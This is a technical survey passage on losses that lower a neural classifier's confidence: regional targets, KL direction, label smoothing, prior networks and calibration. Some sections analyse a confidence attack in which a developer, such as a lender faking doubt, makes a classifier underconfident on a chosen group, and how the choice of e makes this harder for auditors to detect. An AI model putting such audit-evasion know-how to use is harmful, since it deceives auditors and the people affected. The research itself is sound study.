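Rabanser and colleagues prove that a network's confidence can always be altered within a chosen box-shaped region without changing its outputs elsewhere. They construct extra neurons that detect whether an input is in the region and, if so, add fixed numbers to its logits. But the same numbers can lower confidence when the network predicts one class and raise it when the network predicts another. Suppose the neurons add 0, 1.5 and 3 to the three logits. An input with the logits 4, 2, 0 then drops from a confidence of 0.87 to 0.51, but an input with the logits 0, 2, 4 rises from 0.87 to 0.97. Finer control also takes more neurons.

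In practice, they train the network instead, with a separate target for each example. The loss depends on where the example lies:

- outside the region: cross-entropy with the ordinary label
- inside the region: KL(p||t), with the label-biased target t

In DCM, both terms can act on the same input and partly cancel out. Here, no input is subject to both terms, so inside the region the network gets information about the correct class only from the target.

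A more general version multiplies the loss outside the region by 1 − λ and the loss inside it by λ. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a larger λ may reduce accuracy in the region. With a label-biased target, λ shouldn't affect accuracy at the optimum, because the best output for each input doesn't depend on λ. It matters when the network can't minimize both losses at once, for instance because it can't distinguish inputs inside the region from those outside.

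The method was tested on five datasets. For each one, a classifier was trained in the ordinary way, calibrated with temperature scaling, and then fine-tuned with the regional loss.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Chosen region | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | One of 3 classes | A rectangle within the first class | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | One of 20 broad groups | Willows | 1.0% |
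| UTKFace | Age from a photograph, in 12 ten-year groups | White men | 22.9% |
| Credit | Whether a loan will be repaid | Applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who want a home improvement loan | 2.2% |
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Married people in professional specialty jobs | 8.4% |

### What happens to accuracy

The next table gives accuracy inside the region, in percent. The last column is the accuracy of random guessing.

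| Dataset | e | Before fine-tuning | Label-biased target | Uniform target (e = 0) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 0.15 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 33.79 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 91.98 | 92.15 | 6.11 | 5.0 |
| UTKFace | 0.15 | 61.68 | 61.75 | 9.14 | 8.3 |
| Credit | 0.20 | 93.61 | 93.73 | 51.34 | 50.0 |
| Adult | 0.10 | 76.32 | 76.25 | 50.84 | 50.0 |

With the label-biased target, accuracy in the region changed by less than 0.2 points on every dataset, and overall accuracy by less than 0.1. However, this target makes the classifier underconfident in the region, which an auditor can detect. With the uniform target, accuracy in the region fell to about chance.

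The reason is that the divergence from a uniform target treats all classes alike. For three classes, the output 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 has the same loss whether the 0.35 belongs to the correct class or to a wrong one. The loss is at its minimum when all three probabilities are equal. A real network never quite reaches that minimum, so some class always comes out ahead, but nothing in the loss makes it the correct one. The network starts fine-tuning with the correct class far ahead, but the results show that this order doesn't last as the probabilities converge.

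The network's score on willows averaged 6.11% over five runs, so the group it ranked first in a tie must have varied from image to image. Every willow belongs to the tree group, so a network that always ranked the same group first would score either 0% or 100% on willows, and the average over five runs would be a multiple of 20%.

The uniform target also lowered accuracy outside the region on Adult and UTKFace. On Adult, overall accuracy fell 6.9 points, from 85.02% to 78.13%. The region is 8.4% of the data, so the drop inside it accounts for only 2.1 of those points. Accuracy on the rest of the data must have fallen from about 85.8% to 80.6%. The same calculation for UTKFace gives a drop from 55.5% to 52.1% outside the region. The synthetic points and Credit show no such loss.

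Rabanser and colleagues suggest that confidence also falls slightly just outside the region because a network's output changes smoothly between neighbouring inputs. This smoothness is a likely reason that the choice of target affects predictions there. If the target inside the region is label-biased, a neighbouring input of the same class loses some confidence but keeps its prediction. If the target is uniform, the neighbour moves towards a tie, and its prediction can change.

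### When a uniform target is the right one

A uniform target makes sense when no class is correct, as with the house numbers, because there is no label to preserve. Some methods for unfamiliar inputs use a temperature-softened copy of a classifier's own output instead.

It is also right when the developer wants to destroy the prediction. In the birthmark example, a label-biased target would be useless, because an insurer could simply read off the leading class. Ashiq and colleagues therefore minimise

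θ × divergence from uniform on the protected images + (1 − θ) × cross-entropy on the others

with θ = 0.75. They measure success by confidence distance, which is the amount by which the largest probability exceeds 1/K. For a 50-layer network trained on house numbers, the method cut the average confidence distance on protected images to less than a third. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 points on the other training images and 0.04 on test images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy on the other training images dropped sharply once θ went much above 0.75.

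Their theory does not guarantee near-uniform outputs at that setting. They prove an upper limit on how far any probability can be from 1/K, and it shrinks as θ approaches 1. With 50,000 unprotected images, ten classes and θ = 0.75, the limit is 277. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this limit rules nothing out, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

Confidence distance is also an incomplete measure of privacy. Suppose a ten-class skin classifier gives "melanoma" a probability of 0.12 and every other class about 0.098. The confidence distance is only 0.02, but melanoma is still the top class, and anyone with the model's files can see that. Ashiq and colleagues ran several attacks on their models and found that the method was still an effective defence. Another simple check would be to count how often the top class on protected images matches the original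 prediction. The match rate should fall to about chance, as accuracy on willows did.

For most other labelled examples, including the misclassified validation images in DCM, a label-biased target is the better choice.

### How large e should be

The right e depends on what the low confidence is for. A lender faking doubt wants confidence in the region to be as low as possible without changing any predictions. Rabanser and colleagues recommend the smallest e that leaves the predictions unchanged, and found that values between 0.10 and 0.20 worked well.

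Larger values of e preserved accuracy just as well, but made the region harder to separate from other inputs. On UTKFace, the overlap between confidence scores inside and outside the region was 0.11 at e = 0.15, 0.56 at e = 0.5 and 0.91 at e = 0.8, where 1 means identical distributions. On CIFAR-100, the overlap rose only from 0.05 to 0.26. The age classifier is right 57% of the time, so it presumably has many middling confidence scores outside the region too. Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that a larger e therefore makes the attack harder to detect but also less useful.

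A developer who wants confidence to match accuracy should choose e quite differently. If the classifier's accuracy in the region is a, the target for the correct class should also be a. Solving e + (1 − e)/K = a gives

e = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

For willows, with an accuracy of 0.92 and 20 groups, e is about 0.92. This corresponds to label smoothing of only 0.08, slightly less than the standard strength. For white men in UTKFace, e would be 0.58. The experiments' value of 0.15 is far below both, as one would expect from an attack. The formula gives e = 0, a uniform target, only if the classifier does no better than chance. The developer should measure a on held-out examples, because training accuracy is usually too high.

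Very small values of e are risky when there are few classes. On Adult, e = 0.10 sets the target probabilities at 0.55 and 0.45, a gap of just 0.20 between the logits. The gap is even smaller where the features don't determine the label. Suppose 76% of people with the same recorded features earn over $50,000. Because their targets differ, the best single output for the group is about 0.53 against 0.47. The more common label still gets the higher probability, which helps explain why accuracy on Adult held up, but a small error could change the prediction.

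### Spreading the doubt unevenly

The standard label-biased target gives all wrong classes the same probability, though they are rarely equally plausible. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, suggest that the target for a mostly hidden truck could give more probability to other vehicles than to unrelated classes. Rabanser and colleagues describe two ways to do this, but don't test either.

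The first variant spreads the uncertainty only over a set of plausible classes that includes the correct one. If the set has m classes, the correct class gets e + (1 − e)/m, the other plausible classes get (1 − e)/m each, and the rest get zero. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and only "dog" and "fox" are plausible. With e = 0.15, the target is 0.575 for dog, 0.425 for fox and 0 for cat. The correct class still gets at least e more than any other, so a classifier that matches the target predicts the right label.

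This target has two drawbacks. First, confidence can't fall below 1/m, which is 0.5 here, so a threshold of 0.4 would never reject such a photograph. Second, the divergence KL(p||t) is infinite whenever t is zero and p is not. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a loss that uses this divergence would be infinite from the first step. Giving each implausible class a small probability, such as 0.001, keeps the loss finite.

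The other variant gives the correct class e and divides 1 − e among the wrong classes according to chosen weights that add up to 1. This one can easily reverse the label. Take the dog again, with e = 0.15 and weights of 0.7 for fox and 0.3 for cat:

- dog: 0.15
- fox: 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595
- cat: 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255

A network that matches this target classifies the dog as a fox with a confidence of nearly 0.6. The correct class has the highest probability only if e is greater than (1 − e) times the largest weight. With a largest weight of 0.7, e has to exceed 0.41. Even with equal weights, e has to exceed 1/K, so 0.15 is enough for 20 classes but not for three. With two classes, the only wrong class has a weight of 1, so e has to exceed 0.5.

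Rabanser and colleagues call this a generalisation of their original target, but e is now the correct class's whole probability rather than its lead over the others. Setting e = 0 therefore gives the correct class zero probability instead of producing a uniform target. A developer who copied e = 0.15 from the main experiments into this formula could train the network to predict a wrong class.

A safer version keeps e as the correct class's lead. The developer starts with any distribution in which no class is ahead of the correct one, such as 0.4 for dog, 0.4 for fox and 0.2 for cat when the correct class is dog. They multiply each probability by 1 − e, then add e to the correct class. With e = 0.15, this gives 0.49, 0.34 and 0.17. Dog leads by 0.15, and fox gets most of the remaining probability.

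### Targets that depend on how much is visible

So far, every example in the region has had the same e. If the reason for doubt varies between examples, the target can vary too. Liu and colleagues did this for images that random cropping had partly cut off. They drew on a study of human vision in which people recognised objects well until about half of the object was hidden, after which their accuracy fell quickly to chance. If v is the visible share of the image, the target for the correct class is

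1 − (1 − 1/K) × (1 − v)²

and the other classes share the rest equally. With 100 classes, the target is 1 for a complete image, 0.75 when half of it is visible, 0.44 when a quarter is visible, and 0.01 when nothing is. The target becomes uniform exactly when the image no longer contains any evidence for its label.

This let the network learn from much more severe crops. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer network had an error of 20.80% with mild crops and ordinary labels. Severe crops with ordinary labels raised the error by 2.19 points. With the graded targets and less weight on heavily cropped images, the error fell to 18.31%, compared with 19.47% for the best setting of ordinary label smoothing. Most of the gain came from the targets, which alone reduced the error by about two points. The graded targets also cut ECE by more than half when combined with a method that applies other random distortions.

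The approach depends on knowing how much information a distortion removes. Siedel and colleagues extended it to a method that randomly applies one of 14 types of image transformations, including rotation and contrast changes. They estimated the right confidence from human studies, from another network's accuracy on distorted images, and from simple formulas. The estimates for rotation differed widely.

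None of the resulting targets raised accuracy by more than the variation between training runs. A formula like the one above, with targets that fall to chance, made the network less robust to common image corruptions such as noise and blur. Average accuracy on corrupted images fell from 62.6% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 31.0% to 26.4% on TinyImageNet. The graded targets did help when Siedel and colleagues used a single kind of transformation, but the benefit disappeared as they added more.

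They had better results with random erasing, which blanks out part of the image. Graded targets consistently improved accuracy there, and the gain grew as the erased areas became larger and more frequent. As with cropping, the missing area is a reasonable measure of the missing information. The strength of a colour change is a much poorer measure, since a strongly tinted dog is still easy to recognise.

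### Predicting a number instead of a class

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price, so it has no class probabilities to flatten. Rabanser and colleagues adapt their method to models that output a mean μ and a variance σ², where a larger variance means less certainty. Outside the region, the model trains on the usual loss for a normal distribution:

½ × ((y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ²)

Inside the region, it trains only on a penalty that pulls the variance towards a chosen target:

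(ln σ² − ln σ²_target)²

They tried this on a synthetic curve, setting a target variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2) for x between −3 and −2. The true noise there has a standard deviation of only 0.21 to 0.34. After training, the model's uncertainty band clearly widened in that region.

However, the penalty contains neither μ nor the correct value y, so the mean inside the region depends on what the model learns from inputs elsewhere. Similarly, a uniform target doesn't determine which class the model predicts. The mean may still be roughly right on a smooth curve with data on both sides, but there is no reason to expect this in general. Adding the squared error (y − μ)² inside the region would fix this by training the mean without affecting the target for the variance, whereas adding the full normal loss would pull the variance back towards its true value.

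## Choosing the divergence and its direction

With the examples and the target in hand, the developer needs a loss that measures how far the output p is from the target t. Most methods use the KL divergence, which has two directions:

- forward KL: KL(t||p) = Σ t_k ln(t_k / p_k)
- reverse KL: KL(p||t) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / t_k)

Both directions of the divergence are zero only when p equals t, so a network that fits the target perfectly gives the same output with either one. The direction affects how quickly the output approaches t, and where it settles when the target conflicts with another part of the loss.

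### The two gradients

Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to it. For forward KL, only the term −Σ t_j ln p_j depends on the network, and ln p_j equals z_j minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Differentiating gives

∂KL(t||p)/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

This is the ordinary training gradient with t in place of the one-hot label. In reverse KL, each p_j appears both inside the logarithm and as its weight. Raising z_k raises p_k at a rate of p_k(1 − p_k) and lowers every other p_j at a rate of p_j p_k. Collecting the terms gives

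∂KL(p||t)/∂z_k = p_k × (ln(p_k/t_k) − KL(p||t))

When a network outputs probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the target is uniform, the gradient of the forward KL with respect to the top logit is 0.98 − 0.333 = 0.647. For reverse KL, the log ratio for the top class is ln(3 × 0.98) = 1.0784 and the divergence is 0.9867, so the gradient is 0.98 × (1.0784 − 0.9867) = 0.090, about a seventh as large. The next table repeats the calculation for other top-class probabilities, with the remainder split equally between the other two classes.

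| Confidence | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| 0.60 | 0.267 | 0.264 |
| 0.80 | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| 0.90 | 0.567 | 0.260 |
| 0.98 | 0.647 | 0.090 |
| 0.9998 | 0.666 | 0.002 |

Forward and reverse KL are almost interchangeable near the target. At high confidence, the forward gradient levels off at 0.667, while the reverse gradient vanishes because reverse KL to a uniform target can never exceed ln K, which is 1.10 for three classes. Between confidences of 0.98 and 0.9998, reverse KL rises only from 0.99 to 1.10, while forward KL rises from 1.98 to 5.04.

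### Fine-tuning a model that is already confident

Most regional methods start from a trained network, whose confidence is often very close to 1, where reverse KL is weakest. Suppose gradient descent acts directly on the three logits with a step size of 1. Starting from a confidence of 0.98, forward KL lowers confidence below 0.5 in 6 steps and reverse KL in 13. Starting from 0.9998, forward KL needs 10 steps and reverse KL about 420.

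Training updates a real network's weights and doesn't change its logits directly, so these counts are only a rough guide. Optimisers such as Adam also scale up small gradients, but this helps little if another term in the loss has far larger ones. Still, a developer who sees no effect from a reverse penalty in the first few epochs should check the starting confidence before raising the penalty's weight.

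The problem is worse when the network is confidently wrong and the target is label-biased. With e = 0.15 and three classes, the target is 0.433 for the correct class and 0.283 for each of the others. If the network gives the correct class only 0.01 and a wrong class 0.98, forward KL raises the correct class's logit with a gradient of 0.423 and the third class's with 0.273. Reverse KL raises them with gradients of 0.049 and 0.045, so it barely favours the correct class. *FlowCPO* (2026), a paper on training generative models, describes how reverse KL weights errors by the current model's probabilities, so that parts of the target the model rarely produces contribute little. Forward KL is therefore the better choice for the misclassified validation images in DCM if the developer wants to use their labels.

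However, reverse KL can also have the larger gradient. With 100 classes and a confidence of 0.5, its gradient is 1.15, compared with 0.49 for forward KL. A developer who switches direction therefore has to tune the penalty's weight again.

### Label smoothing and the confidence penalty

Two older methods that lower confidence on every training example differ mainly in this direction. Label smoothing with strength s replaces the one-hot label with a mix of 1 − s parts label and s parts uniform distribution u. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the loss splits into

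(1 − s) × ordinary cross-entropy + s × KL(u||p) + constant

This is a forward penalty. The confidence penalty subtracts β times the entropy H(p) from the loss, and KL(p||u) = ln K − H(p), so it is a reverse penalty with weight β. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* pointed out this link in 2017. (Its printed formula for label smoothing has a minus sign before the KL term, which would raise confidence, but the text correctly says to add it.)

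The paper compared the two methods on six tasks. The table gives test results for five of them. Lower is better except for translation.

| Task | Dropout only | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, error (%) | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, error (%) | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 |
| Predicting the next word, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |
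| Recognising speech sounds, error (%) | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |

Neither direction gives the best results on every task. The confidence penalty is clearly better only in next-word prediction, and on CIFAR-10 it stopped helping once the researchers added random distortions to the training images. These results concern accuracy, so they don't show which direction gives better calibration.

The paper also proposed two schedules. One starts with a weak penalty and strengthens it, because early in training the network should learn quickly and overconfidence is mainly a problem near the end. The other applies the penalty only while entropy is below a threshold Γ:

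−β × max(0, Γ − H(p)) subtracted from zero, that is, + β × max(0, Γ − H(p)) added to the loss

The paper prints this term with a minus sign too, so anyone who copies the formula needs to reverse the sign. With three classes, a threshold of 1.0 switches the penalty off once confidence falls to about 0.55. The version with a threshold converged faster in early experiments. It would also suit a chosen region, because the penalty can stop before the classes become equally likely.

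*Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (Adaimi, Kreiss and Alahi, 2019) tested both methods on finding the same person or vehicle in images from different cameras, and found large gains. On a standard set of pedestrian images, mean average precision rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with label smoothing and to 78.2% with the confidence penalty. On vehicles, it rose from 45.7% to 57.7% and 67.5%, respectively. On a set of drone images, however, label smoothing did best.

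The proposed explanation is that the confidence penalty weights errors by the network's current output, so it adapts to each input and focuses on classes with too much probability. This is true of the loss, but its gradient is largest at moderately high confidence and shrinks for the most extreme outputs. The experiments also measure how well the network ranks matching images, which is different from whether its confidence is right.

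### Which direction the regional methods use

Papers often specify only "the KL divergence to uniform", so the reader has to find the direction in a formula or a proof. Ashiq and colleagues describe their loss as the divergence between the softmax outputs and the uniform distribution, and only a later proposition shows that they mean KL(p||u). Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, write out the forward direction for outlier exposure. Their own method trains towards softened copies of the network's predictions with a loss "such as" the KL divergence, which leaves the direction open.

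| Method | Penalty | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| DCM | Cross-entropy to uniform | Forward |
| Outlier exposure | KL(u\|\|p) | Forward |
| CCAT | Cross-entropy to a target that flattens with distance | Forward |
| RCAD | Negative entropy on generated images | Reverse |
| The willow experiment | KL(p\|\|t) with a label-biased target | Reverse |
| Protecting listed images (Ashiq and colleagues) | KL(p\|\|u) | Reverse |

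A quick way to check which direction existing code uses is to feed it a very confident output. If the loss against a uniform target exceeds ln K, the direction is forward.

Both directions have worked in practice, so reverse KL can succeed despite its slow start. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the RCAD experiment that replaced the entropy term with label smoothing on the same generated images and got similar results. But RCAD needs only a small push toward lower confidence, on images nobody will classify, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well either direction reaches a precise target.

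Ashiq and colleagues also tracked confidence and accuracy over a long fine-tuning run. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the confidence distance (the amount by which confidence exceeds 1/K) on the protected images fell from 0.899 to 0.131 after 30 epochs, then rose to 0.665 by epoch 100. Test accuracy fell from 95.2% to 66.4% in the first 10 epochs, then recovered to 85.3% at epoch 30 and 94.0% at the end. For an 8-layer network on CIFAR-100, the confidence distance fell from 0.515 to 0.026 and did not rebound.

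They conclude that large models need early stopping, because the gradients from the protected and ordinary images conflict. Reverse KL may contribute by pulling too weakly on images where the model has become very confident again. It can't be the whole explanation if confidence on every image is near the average of 0.77. At that confidence, with ten classes, the forward and reverse gradients are close, at roughly 0.67 and 0.61. Whatever the cause, a developer should track confidence in the region throughout training, because more epochs may not lower it further.

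### When the penalty competes with the ordinary loss

When both the ordinary loss and the penalty act on an input, as in DCM, forward KL leads to the weighted average of targets derived earlier. With ten classes, a one-hot label and a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, this gives a confidence of 0.70.

For reverse KL, suppose all wrong classes have the same probability. The penalty's gradient on the correct logit simplifies to p(1 − p) × gap, where p is the confidence and the gap is the difference between the correct logit and the others. The ordinary loss contributes p − 1. Setting p − 1 + λp(1 − p) × gap to zero gives

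p × gap = 1/λ

With ten classes the gap is ln(9p / (1 − p)), and for λ = 0.5 the solution is p ≈ 0.68. So at this setting, the direction of the divergence affects the path much more than the end point. This is partly a coincidence, as results at other weights show.

| λ | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.9996 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
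| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A weak reverse penalty hardly affects an input whose label is certain, which could be useful with an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. At λ = 0.1, the model would keep almost all its confidence on familiar images, while its optimal confidence on unfamiliar ones, which have no labels to counteract the penalty, would still be 0.10. But confidence would fall most slowly on unfamiliar images where it started very high. Choi and colleagues used forward KL, so their experiments don't show whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

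The same reasoning changes the earlier estimate of spill-over for a network that can't distinguish willows from other trees. The estimate of 0.84 confidence on every tree assumed forward KL. With the reverse penalty that Rabanser and colleagues used, the confidence would be 0.94. Other trees would lose less confidence, but willows would too, making it harder to distinguish a failure to learn the region from a penalty with no effect.

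### Training a distribution over outputs

The direction of the divergence matters most when the network predicts a distribution over possible softmax outputs instead of a single one. A softmax output can be flat because the input is familiar but ambiguous, like a blurred animal that could equally be any of three species, or because the input is unlike anything in the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) proposed prior networks to separate these cases.

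A prior network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible set of class probabilities. The distribution has one positive parameter α_k per class. The average class probabilities are α_k/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters, and a larger α₀ concentrates the distribution around that average. If α_k = exp(z_k), where z_k is a classifier's logit for class k, the average is the softmax output. An ordinary classifier therefore already has the necessary outputs, although ordinary training does not constrain α₀.

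For three classes, the parameters (34, 34, 34) and (1, 1, 1) both give an average of one third per class. The first distribution is sharply peaked at that point and represents known ambiguity, while the second is flat and represents an unfamiliar input. Mutual information, the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the outputs, distinguishes the two, at about 0.01 for the first and 0.27 for the second.

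The 2018 method trained with forward KL towards a sharp Dirichlet on familiar inputs and a flat one on unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, found a flaw in this. If people label a certain kind of blurred image "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, the target Dirichlets have parameters (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1) under the paper's settings. Forward KL combines them into an arithmetic mixture, with one peak at full confidence in "cat" and another at full confidence in "dog". No single Dirichlet can match this mixture well, and forward KL heavily penalises missing either peak, so the best fit spreads out.

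With forward KL, the best fit is about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17). Its total of 0.73 is below the flat target's 3, so the network rates a familiar but ambiguous image as less familiar than a truly unfamiliar one. The fit also gives "fox" an average probability of 0.23, although nobody chose that label. Reverse KL combines the targets into a geometric mixture, which for Dirichlets means averaging the parameters. The result is (51, 51, 1), which has a single peak halfway between cat and dog and gives fox an average probability of 0.01.

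This problem doesn't arise with ordinary softmax outputs, because the average of two sets of class probabilities is also a valid output. Malinin and Gales also note that forward KL would be sensible if the correct Dirichlet were known for each input. The problem comes from building each target from a single label.

Their experiments agree with the analysis. The table shows classification error in percent. They could not train the forward version on the datasets with more classes.

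| Dataset | Ordinary network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | – | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.7 | – | 40.3 | 36.9 |

The comparison puts forward KL at some disadvantage, because these runs left out the extra cross-entropy term it needs for competitive accuracy. Reverse KL was also better at detecting unfamiliar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 91.6% to 95.7% on scenes and from 92.4% to 95.7% on TinyImageNet. But it did not compensate for poorly chosen training data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar training data, AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was only 57.8%, compared with 76.5% for the ensemble.

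For adversarial images, Malinin and Gales then used a target much like the label-biased one. The correct class gets a parameter of 2 and every other class gets 1, so the network should predict the correct class with low confidence. On CIFAR-10, attackers who knew the defence and ran 1,000 steps reached a joint success rate of 0.25, compared with the maximum of 0.5 against every other model. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller, and the tests covered only attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

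Later reviews are cautious about these networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says that reverse KL improves uncertainty estimates, but that the wider family is known to be prone to overconfidence on very unfamiliar inputs and sensitive to the penalty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) reports doubts about evidential deep learning, a related method that also predicts a Dirichlet. The method's measure of missing knowledge should shrink to zero with unlimited data, but it may not do so.

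Evidential deep learning often includes a KL penalty towards a flat Dirichlet. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the usual version first resets the correct class's parameter, so the penalty mostly discourages evidence for wrong classes. This is quite different from lowering confidence in the correct class, although the formula is similar. The direction of the KL also causes confusion. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the 2018 prior networks as using reverse KL, but their formula puts the target first.

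### Recent comparisons and other losses

Recent head-to-head tests come mostly from language models, where a KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference distribution, and their results conflict. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for training a small model on mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL did significantly better. The paper attributes this to reverse KL forcing the model to imitate the reference, a rough heuristic, too strictly.

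A uniform target has no main peak, and a softmax output can match it exactly. The common summary that forward KL covers the whole target while reverse KL concentrates on its main peak is therefore a poor guide to regional penalties. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) gives this summary. The finding about entropy is more relevant, because the high entropy that hurt mathematical reasoning is what a developer wants in the chosen region.

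Adding the two directions avoids the vanishing gradient. At the output 0.98, 0.01, 0.01, the sum's gradient on the top logit is 0.737. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, used this symmetric divergence with the opposite sign, to raise confidence and make repeated training runs agree more often. On CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 15.2% to 21.8%, compared with 17.4% when they rewarded low entropy instead. They chose the weights separately for each method, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result is consistent with the gradients, because the low-entropy reward's gradient shrinks toward zero as confidence approaches 1, while the gradient of the symmetric divergence's forward part stays large.

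Other bounded losses share the weakness of reverse KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares p and t with their average and never exceeds ln 2. At the same output, its gradient on the top logit is 0.032, compared with 0.038 for the squared difference between p and t and 0.090 for reverse KL. Bounded losses limit the influence of a few badly chosen examples, but that makes them slow to correct a network that is already very confident.

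Energy-margin losses act on an input's energy rather than its output probabilities. The energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and the loss pushes it above one threshold for unfamiliar inputs and below another for familiar ones. Subtracting 5 from every logit raises the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax output unchanged. An energy margin can help a detector that uses energy as its score, but it doesn't guarantee lower confidence, so a developer who needs low confidence still has to penalise the output probabilities.

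## Lowering confidence to improve calibration

A developer may want an overconfident network to be better calibrated in general, rather than less confident in a particular region. The simplest penalty for this is label smoothing, which lowers the target confidence on every training example. Later methods act only on some examples, which they select during training by how confident the network is or how badly it does on them. An alternative to all of these methods is temperature scaling, which takes less compute and never changes the predicted class.

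### Label smoothing

With strength s and K classes, the target is 1 − s + s/K for the correct class and s/K for each of the others. The network matches it when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by

gap = ln(1 + K(1 − s)/s)

With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the correct class's logit and each of the others. The loss rises again if the gap gets larger, so the logits stop growing. Ordinary training has no such stopping point. At the standard smoothing strength of 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 4.5 for ten classes, 6.8 for 100 and 9.1 for 1,000, and the confidence is about 0.9 in each case.

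Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2016) to reduce overfitting and raise accuracy. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton later reported in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) that it could also improve calibration.

Recent results are mixed. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, trained four networks on each of the CIFAR datasets. Label smoothing cut the average ECE from 15.0% to 5.2% on CIFAR-100, but only from 4.0% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10. The change on CIFAR-10 may be small because smoothing turned overconfidence into underconfidence. At a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target confidence for ten classes is 0.91, and these networks are right about 95% of the time. A network that reached the target on every image would be underconfident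 by 0.04, which would make its ECE about the same as before smoothing.

Label smoothing can also make calibration much worse. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Learning*, found that it raised ECE from 4.8% to 10.5% on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes. When they distorted the training images more heavily, label smoothing raised ECE from 2.4% to 19.7%. Their comparison puts label smoothing at a disadvantage, though, because they chose each method's settings for the best accuracy. A developer who cared about calibration would probably have picked a lower strength.

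Label smoothing sets the same target for a sharp photograph and a barely recognisable one, so a classifier's confidence can be wrong on individual inputs even when it is right on average.

In theory, label smoothing shouldn't change how a classifier ranks inputs by confidence. If a class has true probability q, its best output is (1 − s)q + s/K, where s is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and s = 0.1, a true probability of 0.95 becomes a confidence of 0.865, and 0.50 becomes 0.46. Both are underconfident but still in the right order, so a threshold would work as well as before. But real networks don't fit all their data equally well, and in experiments the order does change.

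### Why it makes abstaining harder

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a 50-layer network and a transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in street scenes, varying only the strength of label smoothing between runs. When the networks had to answer every time, smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate slightly. When they could abstain, the networks trained without smoothing soon did better, and the gap grew with the smoothing strength. The smoothed networks had to reject almost every ImageNet image to keep the error rate among accepted predictions at 1%. In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of the sidewalk for road, but only the smoothed one was extremely confident.

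Xia and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients. For logit k, the gradient of the ordinary loss is p_k − q_k, where q_k is the true probability of class k. With label smoothing it is p_k − (1 − s)q_k − s/K. The difference is

s × (q_k − 1/K)

A positive value means that label smoothing lowers the logit relative to ordinary training. For the predicted class, q_k is the probability that the prediction is right. So label smoothing lowers the top logit most when the prediction is right, and barely lowers it, or even raises it slightly, when the prediction is wrong.

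With ten classes and s = 0.1, label smoothing adds 0.09 to the gradient on the correct class's logit and −0.01 to the gradient on every other logit. If the prediction is certainly right, the correct class has the top logit, and label smoothing reduces its lead. If the prediction is certainly wrong, another class has the top logit, and its lead over the correct class becomes larger than it would be under ordinary training. When a right and a wrong prediction start with the same confidence, label smoothing therefore makes the wrong one more confident relative to the right one.

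This argument concerns training gradients, but all the tests use new images, so it explains the results only if the effect carries over to them. Some direct evidence indicates that it does. Among new images with the same confidence, the smoothed networks had higher top logits on wrong predictions than on right ones, while the ordinary 50-layer network's top logits were about equal on both.

By the same argument, the damage should be greater on data the network has learned less well. To test this, Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, and had each network accept the 10% of images it was most confident about.

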